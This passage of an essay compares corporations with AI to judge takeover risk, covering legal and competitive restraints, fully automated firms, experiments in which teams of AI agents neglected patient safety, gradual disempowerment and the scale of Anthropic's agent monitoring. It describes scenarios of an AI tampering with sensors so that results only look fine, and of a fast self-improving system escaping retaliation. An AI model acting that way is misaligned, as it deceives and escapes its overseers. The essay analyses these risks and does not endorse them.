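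This protection is strong against sudden, obvious harm to everyone, but much weaker against harm to outsiders, such as smokers, or slow harm that everyone shares. An oil company's employee receives all of her salary but suffers only a tiny fraction of the harm from the warming the company causes. So Stross's complaint that Musk's companies would cook the planet their own shareholders live on is compatible with Yudkowsky's point.

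An AI has no human members to object, and a company staffed by AI would have fewer of them. But this doesn't tell us what the AI would want. Yudkowsky says that a paperclip maximizer, unlike a company, wants to kill all opposition, but it has that desire because people imagined it that way. Grace suspects that real systems could learn values close to human ones from examples, as image generators have learned to draw faces that almost always have a nose. Jenner and Treutlein reply that the dangerous errors are of a different kind, in which a system might learn to satisfy people in ordinary situations but, in an unusual one, tamper with the sensors so that everything only looks fine. Companies have a similar problem with managers who falsify figures to meet their targets, but auditors are at least as clever as most managers.

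### Rivals and the law

A company that wanted to take over would meet a great deal of resistance. Arbital lists the sources as other companies of the same size, larger alliances of companies, governments, public opinion and the trading partners the company depends on. All of these consist of humans, who think as fast as the company's own staff and are often at least as clever.

The law also punishes managers personally. If murdering a competitor's chief executive would earn a company $500 million, a manager who owned one per cent of the shares would gain $5 million but might spend the rest of his life in prison. The people who would have to arrange the murder therefore have good reason to refuse.

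Private interests can also weaken the restraints. Stross cites Ernest Marples, who was Britain's transport minister in the 1960s, when the government cut back the railways and built motorways. Marples made a considerable fortune from shares in a motorway builder. But an industry that has captured its regulator still faces competitors, courts and voters, and in practice these have been enough to stop companies from seizing control of countries like Britain.

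AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* suggests that similar restraints could work on AI. People avoid being overpowered by companies that are more competent than any individual, so perhaps they could keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make the systems compete for users. Companies are harder to restrain in one way, because the law already treats them as persons, while AI systems may never get that status. But competition protects customers only if somebody can tell good products from bad ones. If AI systems become much more capable than people, other AI systems will probably have to make that judgment, and they will help only if they don't side with the systems they judge.

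Yudkowsky describes how the restraints could fail altogether. One AI project might be two months ahead of its nearest competitor, a small lead at human speed. If its system then began improving itself and thinking thousands of times faster than people, that lead could become an enormous advantage. Companies deal fairly with each other partly because a cheated partner can retaliate later, and a system that nobody could retaliate against would lack that reason. This scenario rests on several predictions, including fast self-improvement and a lead that nobody closes, whereas the restraints on companies are documented.

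### Are governments a better comparison?

Another objection is that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company, and the greatest danger from AI presumably comes from the most powerful systems. Governments also have a much worse record than companies. They have built enough nuclear weapons to devastate the world and have come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power and caused disasters for millions of people. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none has lasted forever.

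Governments also explain part of the companies' good record. They wouldn't let a company keep a nuclear arsenal, though some company quite possibly would if it could. The East India Company shows what can happen when no local government is strong enough to stop a company. It conquered much of India with its own army and governed it until 1858, when a stronger organisation, the British state, removed it from power.

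This makes companies less reassuring as an example, since it shows that they have behaved tolerably under supervision. It doesn't fully answer Grace, who could repeat her substitution with governments and point out that humanity has survived them too. But the claim that governments pose no existential risk is much harder to defend, because some of them have nuclear weapons.

### Which conclusion survives

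Of the three conclusions people draw from the analogy, the weakest is that AI is nothing to worry about. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* offers a version of it, describing corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning "precedented therefore harmless". Companies have been tolerable while humans staffed them, rivals kept pace with them and governments were stronger than they were. A machine might meet none of those conditions. Grace's argument still counters anyone who infers extinction directly from "cleverer than a person, with different goals", because the example of companies suggests that those two properties aren't enough to cause it.

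The case for controlling companies more tightly still holds, because it never depended on their being superintelligent. Yudkowsky complains, on Arbital and elsewhere, that this case draws attention away from AI. His complaint is fair against people who use the case to change the subject, but it is not an argument against regulating tobacco.

The most defensible part of the analogy is the hope that we can learn from companies how to control AI. The commenter who criticised the efficiency test thinks that a good method for aligning organisations would be worth examining for AI, and that an idealised corporation is a better starting point for thinking about AI than an idealised human. The methods that have worked on companies rely on rivals that can compete with them, managers who fear prison and a government strong enough to enforce the law, so nobody has to trust a company's intentions. An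 AI doesn't fear prison, so its owners would have to be liable instead, and they could restrain it only while they could understand what it was doing and stop it.

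## When corporations run on AI

Miles left companies' use of AI out of his comparison because including it makes the problem recursive. People would be using companies to understand AI while the companies were themselves partly AI. The omission mattered little in 2018 but matters much more now, because nearly every limit he found exists because companies are made of people, and some companies have begun to hand much of their work to software.

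### Firms without people

In *Ascended Economy?*, an earlier post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software, each time for good commercial reasons. It ends up making batteries only for other automated companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described how such a firm might work in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He assumed that AI can do basically anything a person can, and argued that most people overlook the advantages it gains from being digital.

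A company with one AI that is an excellent engineer could copy it, skills and judgement included, for little more than the cost of the computing. It could also copy a team that works well and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Since the cost of training would be spread across all the copies, the company could afford to give its AI engineers far more education than any person gets.

Patel expects an even bigger change in management. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow what some 200,000 employees are doing, so he relies on filtered reports. Patel imagines an AI Pichai whose copies replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, while a central "mega-Sundar" absorbs whatever the copies learn. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one executive, which could simulate how a regulator would respond to a takeover before making a bid.

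Such a firm would largely avoid Miles's limit on latency, since none of its decisions would have to wait for a human. It would still have to wait for factories, courts and customers. But regulators who took years to deal with Uber would face a company that could prepare for each of their moves in minutes.

Copying does less for the quality of a company's best idea. Copies of one model have the same training, so their ideas will tend to be similar. If the correlation between them were 0.95, the earlier formula would give an average of about 122 for the best idea from a million copies, which is less than the 136 it gives for a thousand people with a correlation of 0.7. The 0.95 is only an illustration, but the problem is real. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests across services.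 With two of the models, groups did markedly better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. An automated firm would therefore gain more from improving its best mind than from copying it, and Patel expects the chief executive to get a great deal of the computing power.

He is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

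### How far AI companies have gone

Companies that build AI can use each new model on their own work. Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026), makes the model Claude. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

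These figures measure the amount of code, and writing code is only part of developing an AI. AP (2026) reported that METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. By Amdahl's law, development would be twice as fast if about half of the work had become 45 times as fast and the rest had not sped up. This comparison is rough because the two figures start from different years. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

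In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development on models, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" a task means completing most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision (Huamani, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*, 2026). To get the figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into types (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each type was. None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude was grading its own contribution, which is a weakness of the method.

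OpenAI's figures are closer to a test of independent work, because its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers how well its agents do research tasks without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

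OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. So these companies can now do many tasks at software speed, but they still wait for people to make decisions between tasks.

### Accepting what nobody can judge

Miles argued that a company can use only those ideas that its leaders recognise as good. Mathematicians have found a way round this limit by having computers check proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines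 long, and reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed by computer both this proof and a later version of only 76,000 lines.

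Such quick checks were possible because the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check by fixed rules whether each step follows from earlier ones. This takes no insight, however strange the idea behind a step. People have to make sure that the checker works and that the final theorem states the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't have to understand the argument in between. If AlphaGo's move 37 had come with a proof that it won the game, a corporation playing Go could have accepted it immediately.

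Business strategy has no such checker. Lean needs an exact statement to prove and assumptions to prove it from. A company considering a merger would have to write down how its customers, competitors and regulators will behave, and nobody knows how to do that. A proof that the merger will be profitable would be only as reliable as the forecasts it was based on. The directors may not agree on what counts as success. Checkers can still help with parts of the work, such as checking that a program meets its specification.

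The market is the nearest thing to a checker for strategy. Patel thinks even a very efficient automated firm would need profits and losses as a slow but unbiased test of its plans, which could otherwise drift from reality. But this test, like Miles's exploding rocket, comes after the company has spent the money.

A company could instead let an AI choose among the ideas. Its strategy would then be limited only by the AI's judgement. If that judgement were far better than any person's, the company could become superintelligent in the sense Miles denied. But its owners would have no good way to tell whether the AI was choosing well or in their interest. Patel expects the principal-agent problem to get worse at this point, because the AI executives would suddenly know everything while the shareholders would still know "roughly nothing".

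### Teams of agents

Patel expects the principal-agent problem to disappear inside the firm, because copies of one mind would all work for the company. He also expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Experiments with current models give some reason to doubt this.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team's project manager split the work into eight modules, one for each of its eight coders, who couldn't message each other. One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

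No software could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people. Even perfect choices would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how many lives to give up to save money.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about thirty times with each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. But when the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

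The transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest an explanation. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the complete software, to notice that it was harming patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each leave an emergency to somebody else. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker in the news task, but tests of possible remedies also support this explanation. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help, but making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and giving everyone a written safety specification brought most teams back to about the level of a single agent.

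Those agents shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios in four settings to study agents that serve different people. It compared a single coordinator acting for all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The table shows results for two Claude models as percentages of the best achievable outcome. The agents in these teams could communicate.

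| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the remaining setting, where personal assistants placed group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

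Some of the reasons resemble common problems in human offices. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the user's request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the message in view only 47–67% of the time when it placed the order.

So at least some failures of human organisations persist without human members. The agents had no careers to protect and no reason to be lazy. This suggests that the failures come partly from dividing up work and information. Alternatively, the models may have learned such habits from human writing.

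These failures are much easier to fix in software than in a human company, though, because no company can change the habits of all its employees as quickly as it can change software. In the clinic, giving every agent three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's. In the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran the episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed. With no changes, the teams honoured the request in 46% of the reruns. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%.

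The coordinator's success also supports part of Patel's case. The coordinator was a small version of mega-Sundar, a single mind with everyone's information, and it usually did better than separate agents. Patel expects future copies to share their internal representations directly. This might prevent more misunderstandings than text messages do, but neither study tested it.

### Can well-behaved parts make a misaligned whole?

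The sepsis experiment suggests they can. Each coder could do a reasonable job on its own module while nobody looked after the patients. The same model took much better care of them when it worked alone. Alexander worries about a similar effect across an economy. Suppose a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it serves, and each layer's aims differ slightly from those of the layer it supplies. If 99% of the original purpose was preserved at each step, about 37% would remain after all hundred.

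An agent that knows the software is missing fatal infections, but ignores this because the fault is in somebody else's module, is arguably not well behaved, and developers could try to train this flaw away. But they also train agents to keep to their instructions, for good reason, since an agent that interferes outside its task can do harm too.

A more convincing reply is that the experiment exposed a bad organisation, which the researchers then repaired by appointing a safety lead. An automated company could test a whole team many times and copy the version that worked. This is a good answer for a single company whose managers want to find the problem, although they would have to test the team on each kind of work, since Mythos Preview's gap was 59 points on one job and 3 on another. The reply is much less reassuring about a market, where nobody can appoint a lead for all the companies.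 Regulators come closest to that role, but they would still struggle to keep up.

### Restraint without human workers

A company without human members would also lack the restraint that comes from staff who don't want to die or go to prison. Alexander concludes that an automated company would have no scruples except those its programmers gave it, so the political problem of regulating companies would become the technical problem of aligning AI.

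*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that much more than conscience is at stake. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, strikes no longer threaten employers, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens. People could lose their influence over the economy and the state this way even if no AI were hostile and AI abilities never jumped suddenly. Nobody would have to intend it, because a company that kept people involved in its decisions would be slower and would tend to lose business to companies that didn't.

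People can check only a little of the work at this scale, as Anthropic's monitoring shows. IT之家 reports that the company's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026 and an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50.

But people can control an institution without working for it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of its directors, and a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Neither the trust nor the founders would lose a vote if software replaced the entire staff. Alexander argues more broadly, against his own scenario, that companies exist because somebody wants what they sell and that every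 chain of ownership should end with human beings, so an economy that served nobody could arise only by accident. Pensioners are an encouraging precedent, because governments look after them although most no longer work.

This is a serious objection, but votes and shares give people control only if they can tell what they are controlling, and Patel's shareholders can't. Shares also protect only their owners, so everyone else would depend on governments that no longer needed their labour.

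*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies another weak point, their assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is far from certain, because workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and companies that stop paying wages also lose customers. One of Alexander's readers argued that the economy can change only as fast as people put AI in charge of it, which leaves them opportunities to choose something else. Those opportunities matter most early on, while automation is making companies richer and few people have lost anything by it.
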